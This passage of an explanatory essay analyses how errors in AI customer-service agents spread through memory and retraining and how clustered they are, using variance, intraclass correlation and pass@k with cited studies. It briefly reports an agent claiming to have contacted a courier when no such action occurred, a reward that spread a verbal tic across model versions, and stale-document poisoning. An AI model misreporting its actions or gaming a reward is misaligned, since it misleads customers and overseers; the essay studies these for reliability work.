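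How far a wrong record spreads depends on how many new wrong records it creates. In an invented example, the retailer's agent retrieves a wrong gift-card answer in 20 later conversations, and in two of them it gives a wrong answer where it would otherwise have given a right one. If the software stores every conversation, one wrong record leads to two more, then four, and the number keeps doubling until few gift-card questions are left to get wrong. If a filter stops 70% of the wrong records, each one that is stored leads to only 0.6 new ones on average. The chain then dies out after an average of 2.5 records, counting the first (1 ÷ (1 − 0.6)), and about five later customers get wrong answers as a result. In this example, a filter only has to stop more than half of the wrong records to prevent runaway growth.

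Other agents store rules drawn from past tasks, such as "refund to the original card". Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe how the error in a faulty rule can persist after the rule is deleted. The agent follows the rule, the software records what the agent did, and a later round of learning draws a new rule with the same error from those records. Deleting the first rule leaves both the records and the new rule in place. They call this error reproduction.

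Wang and colleagues' remedy is to keep the records but discard each rule after one use. This beat storing the rules in all four comparisons. On simulated household tasks, success rose from 26.7% to 54.7% for Llama 4 Scout, but only from 92.7% to 96.0% for the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Next. The improvement doesn't prove that old errors were producing new ones, since stored rules can also be badly suited to the next task. In most of the six settings, rules derived from a suspect rule were more often suspect themselves, but Wang and colleagues say this is only an association.

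They also tried correct and deliberately wrong rules on 30 tasks. The agent completed 23% with no rules, 40% with correct ones and 20% with wrong ones. It completed only about one task fewer with wrong rules than with none, so an agent doesn't always follow a bad rule. Discarding every rule would also give up the considerable gain from correct ones.

Removing just the bad part can be difficult. *When Non-Adversarial Noise Hurts Learning* (2026) gives examples of rules that combined a clause from irrelevant text in the task with a clause stating a real requirement. The software could only delete whole rules, so removing the irrelevant clause would also remove the useful one.

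A shared memory can even turn a correct answer into an error. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that take information valid for one user and misapply it to another. If the retailer once refunded a gift card in cash as a favour, that conversation would contain no fault, but the agent might store the case and promise cash to the next customer who asks.

Wu and colleagues' agent keeps each customer's memory separate, which prevents errors from spreading between customers through memory. None of these experiments tested a live customer-service agent, and it isn't clear how many such agents share memories between customers.

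### From one version to the next

Retraining carries errors further because what a model learns from old conversations is stored in its weights, which affect every new conversation. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how a company tries to prevent this in customer service. It describes an agent that serves customers of Keeta, Meituan's food-delivery service, in seven regions. Keeta wanted to replace GPT-5.4 with a smaller model of its own and began by training that model on transcripts from the existing system.

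An admission filter decides which transcripts qualify. It first keeps one complete copy of each conversation, then rejects any with language defects (such as words from an unrelated language in the middle of a reply), invalid sequences of actions, known bad habits or too much text for the model. A language model then reads each remaining conversation together with the tool results and order facts, and labels it "no problem", "problem" or "inconclusive". The filter admits only "no problem" conversations. The language model's check should catch an agent that claims to have contacted a courier when the log records no such action, which someone reading only the dialogue would miss.

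If the retailer used this filter, a wrong answer based on the outdated help page would probably still pass, because it would match the company's own documents. The filter doesn't count low satisfaction or a request for a human as proof of a defect, so a complaint might not help. That rule is reasonable, since customers also complain about correct answers, but it excludes possible evidence of an error. The filter is also designed to report a problem only when the evidence is conclusive, which usually means missing some real problems. After discovering the outdated page, the retailer could remove all gift-card conversations from the affected days, if it knew the dates.

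The next step could magnify any errors that get through. Jiang and colleagues divide the training set as equally as they can among regions and types of request, so that common requests don't crowd out rare ones. If gift cards made up 1% of the retailer's traffic but 5% of its training set, errors about them would have five times as much weight in training as in real traffic.

Keeta's new model was trained on approved transcripts, but inspectors confirmed failures in 6.42% of its conversations, compared with 4.60% for GPT-5.4. Inherited errors may have contributed, but the researchers mainly blame rare situations that the transcripts covered poorly.

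From then on, the model learns from its own failures. An outside model inspects its conversations and works out whether the model, the instructions or a tool was at fault, and only the model's own mistakes lead to retraining. The software cuts each failed conversation just before the first wrong decision, so that the model doesn't learn to continue a conversation that has already gone wrong. The model then retries that one decision, guided by a second copy of itself that has seen the diagnosis and a checked correction.

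After five rounds, the failure rate was 1.97%. An outside model checked for mistakes, so any mistake it shares with Keeta's model could survive every round. A poorly chosen training method can also create a new fault. When the researchers trained Keeta's model only to prefer the corrections over the original mistakes, it began transferring customers to a person immediately and passed only 15.1% of simulated cases.

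### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces how a habit of using the word "goblin" passed between versions of ChatGPT, a general assistant. It is the clearest documented case of a habit passing between versions, though this one was a quirk of style and had nothing to do with customer service or wrong answers.

After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was too familiar. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words in their check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, which didn't seem alarming at the time. Mentions of the creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, and investigators found that they were concentrated in responses from "Nerdy", a personality users could choose that was instructed to be playful and enthusiastic.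 Nerdy produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin".

Nerdy's share of the mentions was therefore about 27 times its share of the responses (66.7 ÷ 2.5). That figure compares Nerdy with an average that includes Nerdy. The rate of mentions in Nerdy responses was about 78 times the rate in all other responses. If 100,000 responses contained 1,000 mentions, the 2,500 Nerdy responses would contain 667 of them, or about 26.7 per hundred responses, and the other 97,500 would contain 333, or about 0.34 per hundred.

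The personality's instructions explained only part of this. OpenAI had also used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and training strengthens those that earn a high reward. One reward was meant to encourage the Nerdy style. The investigators compared answers to the same tasks with and without the creature words, and in 76.2% of the datasets this reward was higher for the answers that had them.

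OpenAI applied the reward only under the Nerdy instructions, yet mentions also rose without them, by nearly the same proportion. It describes a loop with five steps:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a verbal tic.
3. The tic appears more often in the answers the model produces during training.
4. Some of those answers become examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given text.
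5. The model becomes still more likely to produce the tic.

A search of the fine-tuning examples for GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and suspiciously many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

If such a habit grows by the same proportion in every personality, a chart of each personality's share of the mentions will not show the growth. For example, if the rate doubles both inside and outside the Nerdy personality, Nerdy still accounts for two-thirds of the mentions, and its rate is still 78 times the rate outside it.

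OpenAI doesn't report retraining a model without the reward to see whether the mentions of goblins disappeared, and it says only that the evidence "suggests" transfer. But the explanation is convincing, because the company found the reward that favoured the words and the examples that could carry them into later training. A wrong refund rule might not spread as easily, since a competent grader would penalise it, but it could spread if the grader didn't know the correct rule and preferred answers that sounded definite.

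OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, and OpenAI had to add an instruction not to mention them to the prompt of Codex, its programming assistant.

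## Measuring how concentrated errors are

OpenAI traced the goblins in ChatGPT's responses to the Nerdy personality by comparing their rates across personalities. A retailer that hasn't thought of gift cards as a possible source of errors wouldn't know to compare error rates for gift card questions with the rest. It can still find out whether its errors are concentrated on particular inputs, without knowing in advance which ones, by running the same set of inputs several times and checking whether the same ones keep failing.

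### Splitting the variance

Each conversation gets a score of 1 if the agent errs and 0 if it doesn't. The average score is the overall error rate, m. The variance, which is the average squared distance of the scores from m, equals m(1 − m), or 0.0099 at an error rate of 1%.

Two things contribute to it. Repeated runs of one input differ by chance, with a variance of p(x)(1 − p(x)), and inputs differ from one another in their p(x). To check that these account for all of the variance, write p(1 − p) as p − p². Its average over the traffic is m minus the average of p². The variance of p is the average of p² minus m². Adding the two cancels the average of p² and leaves m − m², which is m(1 − m):

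m(1 − m) = average of p(x)(1 − p(x)) + variance of p(x)

The intraclass correlation is the last term divided by the total. For agent C, chance variation between runs contributes 0.01 × 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.99 × 0.004 × 0.996, or 0.00634, out of a total of 0.00986. The remaining 0.00352 comes from the difference in error rates between gift-card questions and all other questions.

| | Variance from chance between runs | Variance from differences between inputs | Intraclass correlation | Chance that an error recurs when the same input runs again |
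|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.00990 | 0 | 0 | 1% |
| Agent B | 0 | 0.00990 | 1 | 100% |
| Agent C | 0.00634 | 0.00352 | 0.36 | 36% |

The last column gives the intraclass correlation a plain meaning. Two runs of an input both err with an average probability equal to the average of p², so the chance that a second run errs, given that the first did, is that average divided by m. This comes to m plus the intraclass correlation times (1 − m), and when errors are rare it is almost the same number as the intraclass correlation itself. If the retailer replayed a day's hundred or so failed conversations, about one would fail again under agent A, all of them under B and about 36 under C. (It would first have to find the failures and restore each customer's account to its earlier state.)

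One run per input is not enough to split the total variance, which depends only on m. More single runs only make the estimate of m more precise. Telling agents A and B apart requires repeating inputs, unless someone guesses the right feature to group the conversations by.

A low intraclass correlation doesn't rule out a shared fault. Most of agent C's errors come from the outdated page, but the correlation is only 0.36 because the page doesn't mislead the agent on every run. Anthropic's 2025 compiler bug might have produced a correlation near zero, since conditions on the servers triggered it, not the customer's message. Conversely, if all the repeats of an input go to the same faulty server, the errors will look as if the input caused them, so it's safer to spread the repeats over different times and machines.

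### What repeated attempts show

Developers more often report two other figures. *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k runs of an input succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all k succeed. For a single input these are 1 − p^k and (1 − p)^k, and the score for a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) is the average over its inputs. With 20 runs, the three agents would score as follows:

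| | pass@1 | pass@20 | pass^20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 99% | 100% | 82% |
| Agent B | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Agent C | 99% | 100% | 91% |

Agent A has the lowest pass^20, because nearly one input in five fails at least once in 20 runs. Agent B has the highest, but its pass@20 stays at 99% because its gift-card inputs fail on every run. The gap between pass@k and pass^k is the share of inputs that pass on some of the k runs and fail on others. A wide gap suggests that failures happen by chance, while a pass@k that stays below 100% as k grows suggests that the agent can't handle some inputs.

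Both figures have to come from each input's own results. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) warn in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that applying the formulas to the pooled success rate generally gives a different result. For agent B, the pooled rate gives a pass^20 of 0.99^20, or 82%, when the true figure is 99%. A smaller error comes from squaring an input's own success rate to estimate pass^2, which gives too high a figure because it counts pairs in which a run is matched with itself. If an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 runs of an input, squaring 0.8 gives 0.64. The correct estimate is the share of pairs of different runs that both succeeded, (8 × 7) ÷ (10 × 9), or 0.62.

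### How much a test set is worth

A company's test set often has many variants of each scenario, for example the same refund request with different names and amounts. If errors cluster by scenario, the variants partly repeat one another's evidence. With S scenarios and n variants of each, the variance of the measured error rate is the between-scenario variance divided by S, plus the rest divided by S × n. Compared with S × n independent tests, it is larger by a factor called the design effect:

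design effect = 1 + (n − 1) × intraclass correlation

With 20 variants per scenario and an intraclass correlation of 0.36, the factor is 7.84, so 1,000 tests give the company about as much information as 128 independent ones. The equivalent number would be 1,000 if errors were purely random and 50, one per scenario, if they were completely clustered.

The relevant correlation is between variants of a task. It may be lower than the correlation between exact repeats, but it can still be large. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) describes tests on 33 types of office task with ten variants each. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 completed 78.7% of the tasks and got all ten variants right for 40.6% of the types. If its errors had been independent, it would have got all ten right for only about 9% of the types (0.787 to the power of 10).

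Ignoring the design effect makes results look much more certain than they are. In a simulation by Milletarì and Kundu, 20 tasks with 20 runs each gave a success rate of 48%. The standard error, a measure of how far an estimate typically is from the true value, was 7.3 percentage points, but treating the 400 runs as independent gave only 2.5. The mistake is easy to make. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) print the formula for independent runs, although their published intervals are far too wide to have come from it. They also show that spreading a fixed number of runs over more tasks can reduce the standard error. If tasks differ five times as much as runs do, 100 tasks with 4 runs each give a standard error 68% lower than 10 tasks with 40 runs each.

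The design effect does not apply to a simple random sample of live traffic. If the retailer picks 1,000 conversations at random, each has the same chance m of containing an error, regardless of what the others contain, so the sample counts as 1,000 independent conversations even for agent B. The design effect does apply if the retailer samples in groups, such as by taking every conversation from each of 50 customers.

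### Fifteen models, five runs each

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest study of consistency in agents, including some that do customer service. It covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model attempted every task five times, with the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its text, set to zero wherever the provider allowed it.

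The customer-service tasks came from τ-bench, in which an agent talks with simulated airline customers and can change bookings or issue refunds. Earlier researchers had found mistakes, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Excluding the faulty tasks matters for measuring clustering because a task with a wrong answer key can fail on every run, however well the agent does. The other 165 tasks came from GAIA, a set of general questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning.

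Their twelve measures cover consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Outcome consistency, the one closest to the intraclass correlation, uses the share of a task's runs that succeed, written p̂:

outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p̂ − 1)²

A task that succeeds five times out of five, or never, scores 1. Four successes score 0.36 and three score 0.04.

Outcome consistency was low across all the models, including the newest. Agents that could solve a task often solved it on some runs and failed on others. They tended to take the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to approach a task. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily, while an overall reliability score that combined consistency, robustness and predictability rose only a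 little. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely on GAIA.

To test how sensitive models are to phrasing, the researchers had GPT-4o reword each task's instructions in five ways without changing the meaning. They divided accuracy on the reworded tasks by accuracy on the originals and capped the result at 1. Results varied widely between models. Most of the leading ones lost little accuracy on the airline tasks, but several lost a lot on GAIA, where a slightly different reading of the task can lead to a completely different web search. Rewording hurt these same models more than random tool failures or changes in data format, which they handled well.

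Sensitivity to wording is a form of clustering, since some phrasings have a higher p(x) than others. Comparing average accuracies can hide this sensitivity. If rewording makes an agent fail ten tasks it had passed and pass ten it had failed, the score is still a perfect 1.

Outcome consistency converts to the intraclass correlation in two steps. First, (2p − 1)² equals 1 − 4p(1 − p), so outcome consistency is 1 minus four times the variance from chance between runs. Dividing that variance by the total and subtracting from 1 then gives:

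intraclass correlation = 1 − (1 − outcome consistency) ÷ (4m(1 − m))

Outcome consistency depends heavily on the overall error rate. A score of 0.81 means purely random errors if the agent errs 5% of the time, but an intraclass correlation of 0.81 if it errs half the time. At the retailer's 1% error rate, agents A, B and C would score 0.96, 1 and 0.97, so the measure would not help tell them apart. One passage in the study's appendix describes the measure as adjusted for the agent's accuracy, but the formula includes no such adjustment. The description may be left over from an earlier version in which readers found a mistake.

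Using only five runs also makes an agent look more consistent than it is, because an inconsistent agent can get the same result all five times by chance. On average, the variance measured across k runs is only (k − 1)/k of the true variance, or 80% for five runs. An agent whose success on every task depended on a coin toss would therefore score 0.2 instead of 0. Multiplying the gap between the score and 1 by 1.25 corrects for this, so a measured 0.70 becomes 0.625. For an agent that errs 30% of the time, this correction lowers the intraclass correlation from 0.64 to 0.55.

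Mustahsan and colleagues' intraclass correlations have the same problem. GPT-4o's value on the hardest GAIA questions was 0.43 with 2 runs per question and 0.30 with 64. Their formula counts chance differences between questions as real ones, and chance differences are larger when each question has fewer runs. Subtracting the within-question variance divided by the number of runs from the between-question variance would remove most of the excess.

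### Random errors and systematic ones

Researchers disagree about how many agent failures are due to chance. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) argues for chance as a cause, based on a benchmark in which 22 models each attempted 108 tool-use tasks three times. When a model succeeds on one run and fails on another run of the same task, lack of ability can't fully explain the failure. The paper attributes such failures to random choices that take the agent off a path that works, and concludes that preventing them requires tighter constraints during a run more than better models.

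*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 runs on 500 programming tasks and found that runs still varied by chance at temperature zero. In one pair of runs, the model's text was identical for the first 93 tokens (words or parts of words). Then one run searched for a particular piece of code, while the other looked more broadly at the files and was the only one of the two to fix the bug.

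One agent, built on the DeepSWE-preview model, solved 34.4% of tasks on a single run, 52.9% at least once in five runs and 15.5% all five times. Chance therefore played a large part, since 37.4% of tasks were solved in some runs but not others. But if every task had had the same 34.4% chance of success, the agent would have solved about 88% at least once and 0.5% all five times. The tasks must therefore also have differed widely and consistently in how likely the agent was to solve them.

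*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) makes the best-known argument for randomness in AI errors. It examines whether advanced AI would fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by acting incoherently. The paper splits a model's error on each question into bias (how far its average answer is from the right one) and variance (how much its answers scatter around that average). "Error-incoherence" is the share of the total error that comes from variance.

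Each question was generally run at least 30 times on Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. Models were more incoherent when they reasoned longer or took more actions. Hard questions usually lead to longer reasoning, but even on the same question, the longer half of the runs was more incoherent than the shorter half. Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions, they were equally or more incoherent, though that trend was noisy.

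For right-or-wrong outcomes with squared error, an input's total error is p, of which p² is bias and p(1 − p) is variance. Incoherence then equals (1 − intraclass correlation) × (1 − m), which gives 99% for agent A, 0% for B and 64% for C. When errors are rare, incoherence is almost exactly 1 minus the intraclass correlation.

The translation doesn't work for their multiple-choice results, because their measure there also includes variation among wrong answers. If an agent gave every gift-card customer a different wrong refund date, Hägele and colleagues would call much of that error incoherent. For the retailer, though, this agent is like agent B, because every one of those customers gets a wrong answer.

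Which repairs work depends on whether the errors come from bias or variance. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several answers reduced variance but not bias. If the retailer's agent produced three answers to each question and sent the majority answer, agent A's errors would fall from 100 a day to about 3, while agent B's would stay at 100. Agent C would lose nearly all its scattered errors, but its gift-card errors would increase from 60 to about 65, because a wrong answer that is produced 60% of the time wins a vote of three about 65% of the time. Voting also suits answers better than actions, because an action such as a refund should be carried out only once.

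### Which tasks and models lean which way

The most useful evidence for customer service comes from Thinkingbox, a benchmark built at Microsoft and described in *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026). It has 507 service tasks in retail, travel, car insurance and internal staff support, and 18 models attempted each task 20 times. Milletarì and Kundu analysed the results of one model, Qwen3.8-27B, before and after further training, and the intraclass correlation can be calculated from their standard errors. Mustahsan and colleagues measured this correlation directly, with 64 runs per question, on GAIA and on FRAMES, a set of questions whose answers draw on several documents.

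| Tasks | Model | Success rate | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA, easiest level | GPT-4o with search | 23% | 0.56 |
| GAIA, easiest level | GPT-5 with search | 62% | 0.77 |
| GAIA, hardest level | GPT-4o with search | 7% | 0.30 |
| GAIA, hardest level | GPT-5 with search | 44% | 0.63 |
| FRAMES | GPT-4o with search | 64% | 0.74 |
| FRAMES | GPT-5 with search | 77% | 0.50 |
| Thinkingbox, retail | Qwen3.8-27B | 64% | 0.70 |
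| Thinkingbox, retail | Qwen3.8-27B after training | 68% | 0.78 |
| Thinkingbox, staff support at a bank | Qwen3.8-27B | 48% | 0.34 |
| Thinkingbox, staff support at a bank | Qwen3.8-27B after training | 62% | 0.49 |

Every value lies between 0.3 and 0.8, so neither side of the dispute is entirely right. Errors recur more on short, well-defined requests and are more random on long or open-ended ones, which loosely fits what Hägele and colleagues found about length. Of the five Thinkingbox areas, retail had the highest correlation and its tasks needed the fewest actions, 4.4 on average. But car-insurance tasks needed only 4.7, and their correlation was about 0.38.

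Mustahsan and colleagues call a high intraclass correlation "good reliability" and advise trusting a gain in accuracy only if the correlation rises too. That advice suits someone who compares agents on a benchmark and wants repeatable scores, but it would mislead the retailer. Correcting the help page would make agent C more accurate, and the retailer should trust that gain even though the agent's intraclass correlation would fall from 0.36 to about zero.

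Models are harder to sort by consistency than tasks are. On Thinkingbox, Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of runs and completed 47.5% of tasks all 20 times, which implies an intraclass correlation of at least 0.4. Qwen3.8-27B completed 10.9% of tasks every time but 89.4% at least once, so its results were mixed on more than three-quarters of tasks. In *ScienceIDE* (2026), a benchmark of scientific programming, three attempts gave mixed results on 33 of 85 tasks for a Gemini model and on 8 for OpenAI's Astra. These figures suggest that the strongest models are more consistent, but Rabanser and colleagues often found smaller models at least as consistent, and GPT-5 was less consistent than GPT-4o on FRAMES. The findings may conflict partly because a weak model that fails nearly every task is also very consistent.

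The pattern can even reverse between two kinds of task in one benchmark. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests multi-stage analysis, sorts its tasks into tiers called "go", "divert" and "stop". GLM-5.3-Flash was erratic on "stop" tasks and steadier on "go" tasks, while Claude Sonnet 5 was the other way round. On "divert" tasks, 11 of 13 agents had a pass^3 of zero, and the paper concludes that those failures recur. A zero pass^3 alone is weak evidence for that, since an agent with a 50% chance of success on each run would pass all three runs on only one task in eight.

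Some headline figures about randomness don't measure how concentrated errors are. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) attributes about 54% of the variance in its agents' scores to chance between runs. The rest comes from differences between agent set-ups, such as how much information the agent received, not from differences between customers' questions.

None of these numbers applies directly to a live agent. Even the best model on Thinkingbox failed about a third of the time, while Wu and colleagues' agent failed in roughly one conversation in ten. The varied, difficult tasks that benchmark designers choose probably raise the intraclass correlation, and so do faulty answer keys. But benchmarks usually leave out stale help pages and half-finished software updates, which would make a live agent's errors more clustered. A company can find its own intraclass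 correlation only by running its agent several times on each of its own inputs.

Training raised both the success rate and the intraclass correlation of Qwen3.8-27B in all five Thinkingbox areas. Milletarì and Kundu found that training mostly made the model more dependable on tasks it could already solve sometimes, and hardly increased the number it could solve at all. Other agents may improve in the same way. If so, they will make fewer errors, but a larger share of the remaining errors will recur every time a customer asks the same thing.

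## What makes an input a trigger

A high intraclass correlation tells a company that the same inputs keep failing, but not what those inputs have in common. Software engineers were studying that question decades before language models existed. (They call a wrong output a failure. Here it is an error.)

### Failure regions in ordinary software

A fault in an ordinary program does nothing until the right conditions occur. *odc software triggers*, a paper on classifying software defects, describes faults as dormant by nature. A fault that first causes problems after release has often been in the code through months or years of development.

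In a paper in Knight's *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis* (1987), Paul Ammann and John Knight mapped such conditions in programs that students had written to process lists of radar points. They took an input that made a program fail, varied two of the input's numbers across a fine grid while keeping the rest fixed, and marked every grid point where the program was wrong. The marked points formed solid areas, called failure regions, which varied widely in size. The coordinates ran from −40 to 40, and a grid spacing of 0.2 showed one region, while another needed 0.000001.

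Ammann and Knight then tried to escape the regions by moving every radar point slightly and running the program again. Larger moves worked better, and the same move worked much better against some faults than others. A customer does something similar when she rewords a question. Rewording may help if the trigger is a particular phrase, but not if the trigger is that she paid with a gift card.

In *The Variation of Software Survival Time for Different Operational Input Profiles*, Bishop examined 30 faults in two versions of a program for shutting down a nuclear reactor and found that all 30 had connected failure regions. Bishop explains that a misplaced boundary or a wrong table entry affects a continuous range of values, which usually stays in one piece when traced back to the program's inputs, though complicated calculations can split it. One fault affected only about one random input in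 10,000, yet it filled large areas of some of Bishop's maps because it depended on only one or two variables. Similarly, whether the retailer's outdated page causes an error depends on the payment method, not on the product or the customer's tone. Bishop acknowledges that the programs were fairly simple and that many of the faults were large ones caught during development.

Researchers who design software tests sort failure regions into compact blocks, narrow strips and scattered points. Two reviews, *A Taxonomic Review of Adaptive Random Testing* (2019) and *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing* (2020), report that blocks and strips seem to be more common than points. Adaptive random testing therefore spreads test inputs far apart, so that testers don't use several on one region.

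How much harm a region causes depends on how often users' inputs fall in it. *Exploring the Role of Diagnosis in Software Failure* (Hatton, 2001) summarises the classic evidence, Ed Adams's 1984 study of IBM products. About 2% of the faults caused most of the observed failures, and a third of the faults essentially never caused one in practice. Adams concluded that once software had been in use long enough, the typical user would do better to fix most defects only when they caused a problem. Part of the reason is that fixes can introduce new faults.

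The 2% figure has become famous, but Jones (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, points out that Adams's data set is tiny. The data set remains valuable because, unlike most later data on faults, it includes how much customers used the software, which IBM knew because it charged by usage. *Quantitative analysis of faults and failures in a complex software system* found that a very small number of modules contained most of the faults discovered in operation. A blog post carried by ACCU, a programmers' association, argues that the "80/20 rule" for faults is partly right, but that the real percentages are less extreme.

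### How far the comparison holds for language models

The strongest evidence that language models have something like failure regions comes from Kim, Gu and colleagues' *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026). They replaced the names and numbers in school maths problems with blanks and generated about 100,000 versions of each problem. Three small models answered each version several times, and the majority answer counted.

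In the most striking cases, one value in one blank accounted for 86%, 82% and 81% of a model's errors on a problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B tended to fail a problem about sweetened coffee when the recipe's ratio included exactly one cup of water. It converted the cup into 16 teaspoons, although the problem didn't call for a conversion. The model gpt-oss-20b had trouble when a fraction was 2/7, and in one example calculated 2/7 of 84 as 12 instead of 24.

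A live agent's errors are probably less concentrated than this, because the agent normally answers only once, without a majority vote to remove the scattered errors. A vote of three would raise the gift-card share of agent C's errors from 60% to 99%. Kim and colleagues also found less concentration where models erred more often. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite got one problem wrong 2.59% of the time, and those errors were spread fairly evenly. Customer-service agents can have much higher error rates.

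Language models differ from ordinary software in other ways too. Every input inside the regions that Ammann and Knight mapped caused a failure, whereas a language model's probability of failure on an input, p(x), can be anything between 0 and 1. Sentences also have no obvious order, as numbers do, so a tester can't find the edge of a region by taking small steps. For example, "I have had my refund" and "I have not had my refund" differ by one word but have opposite meanings. Even with numbers, a model may fail on 2/7 and handle fractions close to it correctly. Finally, a model's weights contain no single line that an engineer can correct.

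But much of an agent is ordinary software. Its search, refund tool and account look-ups can have the same kind of failure regions as conventional programs, and the model turns their output into fluent sentences.

### Missing, outdated and contradictory documents

An agent's search supplies documents for the model to rely on, and models generally do so even when a document is wrong. In the experiments in *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) on law, software and policy questions, an outdated document turned between 17% and 91% of previously correct answers into wrong ones, depending on the model and subject. When models received the up-to-date document instead, in a comparison using 87 medical questions, no correct answer became wrong, and each of the six models got at least 86 questions right.

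The models could evidently use documents well, but they often failed to detect outdated ones. A retailer's agent is in a worse position, because it probably has no other source for the retailer's current gift-card rule.

Contradictory documents can cause wrong answers even when the search ranks the right one first. *StaleBench* (2026) compares search methods on an agent memory that holds both current and outdated facts. Two methods each ranked the current fact first for 98.9% of queries, but the accuracy of their final answers differed by 65.6 percentage points. The model read the top five results, so outdated facts lower in the list probably caused the gap. If the retailer tested only whether its new gift-card page came first, it could miss the old page in second place.

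When the right document is missing, the trigger is the topic it would have covered. *SuSi-RAG* (2026) describes a chatbot that Bosch uses to help maintenance staff on a production line. Users flagged 529 of its 10,664 answers, and experts confirmed that 400 of those were wrong, or 3.75% of all answers. Nobody checked the unflagged answers, so the true rate may be higher. Plant staff traced some problems to particular combinations of area, line and station whose maintenance records had never been processed. For the retailer, the equivalent might be a newly stocked brand with its own return terms.

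Sometimes the company has never written the rule down. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) describes how a company looks for gaps in what its customer-support agent can consult. The missing information may be a product rule, a fact about the customer, or a decision, such as whether staff may reconsider a refusal. An editor who can't find an answer in any company document has to ask the team responsible and record what they say.

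### Facts that are rare in training data

Without a document, the model uses what it learned in training. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why its errors should then cluster on rare facts.

Kalai and colleagues start with a simpler task, telling true statements from false ones. A model can learn to do this for spelling because spelling follows patterns. Birthdays don't, so a model that never saw someone's birthday in training can't tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones. They prove that, under conditions that models roughly meet after their first stage of training, a model's error rate when producing statements is at least about twice its error rate when sorting an even mix of true and false ones. On unseen birthdays the model can only guess, so it sorts about half the statements wrongly and therefore gets nearly all the birthdays wrong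 when it has to produce them.

The Good–Turing estimate offers a way to estimate how many facts the model has never seen. Under this estimate, the chance that the next observation will be new is roughly the share of past observations that occurred exactly once. So if 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

This is a theorem about models after their first stage of training, not a measurement of finished agents. Later training can teach a model to say that it doesn't know. The bound also weakens if the model's probabilities don't match real frequencies, a relationship that *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) examines. An earlier version of the theory, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), supports letting the model look facts up in a database, as an agent does when it searches.

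Kalai and colleagues also asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

For the retailer, a question about descaling a best-selling kettle is fairly safe, because the training data probably contained many pages about it. A question about whether an old lid fits a discontinued model is riskier, because the training data probably contained little about it. If the agent's search also finds nothing, the agent may give the customer a confident guess.

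### Misleading sentence forms

A model can also learn to associate a subject with the way people usually write about it. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) deliberately created this problem by training OLMo-2 models of three sizes on 21,606 examples in which each kind of fact, such as a place's country or an artist's genre, had its own grammatical pattern. They then tested the models on facts written in another kind's pattern.

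| Model size | Accuracy with the usual pattern | Accuracy with another kind's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 93% | 42% |
| 7 billion | 92% | 51% |
| 13 billion | 94% | 40% |

The largest model did no better than the smallest. It also gave the trained answer 93% of the time when the researchers kept the pattern but replaced key words with their opposites. It evidently relied heavily on the pattern when it should have used the meaning.

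Ordinary training data would rarely tie form to subject so tightly, and the results for models already in use were mixed. When the sentence pattern came from another subject, OLMo-2-7B's accuracy at judging the sentiment of short messages fell from 85% to 48%. Llama-4-Maverick's accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another fell only from 84% to 81%.

The risk is probably greatest for companies that train a small model on their own transcripts. If nearly every question in those transcripts that begins "Can I still" is about returns, a customer who asks "Can I still change the delivery address?" might get the returns policy.

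### Instructions that conflict only in certain cases

Two instructions in a system prompt can each be sensible and still conflict. The retailer might tell its agent to send every refund to the original means of payment, and never to put money on an expired gift card. These rules conflict only when someone returns a purchase made with a gift card that has since expired. If 5% of the retailer's 10,000 daily conversations concern refunds and 2% of those involve an expired gift card, this happens ten times a day.

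In those ten conversations, the agent must break a rule unless it brings in a member of staff, and it may not break the same rule each time. A prompt with 40 instructions contains 780 pairs of instructions (40 × 39 ÷ 2), so its author is unlikely to have thought through every pair.

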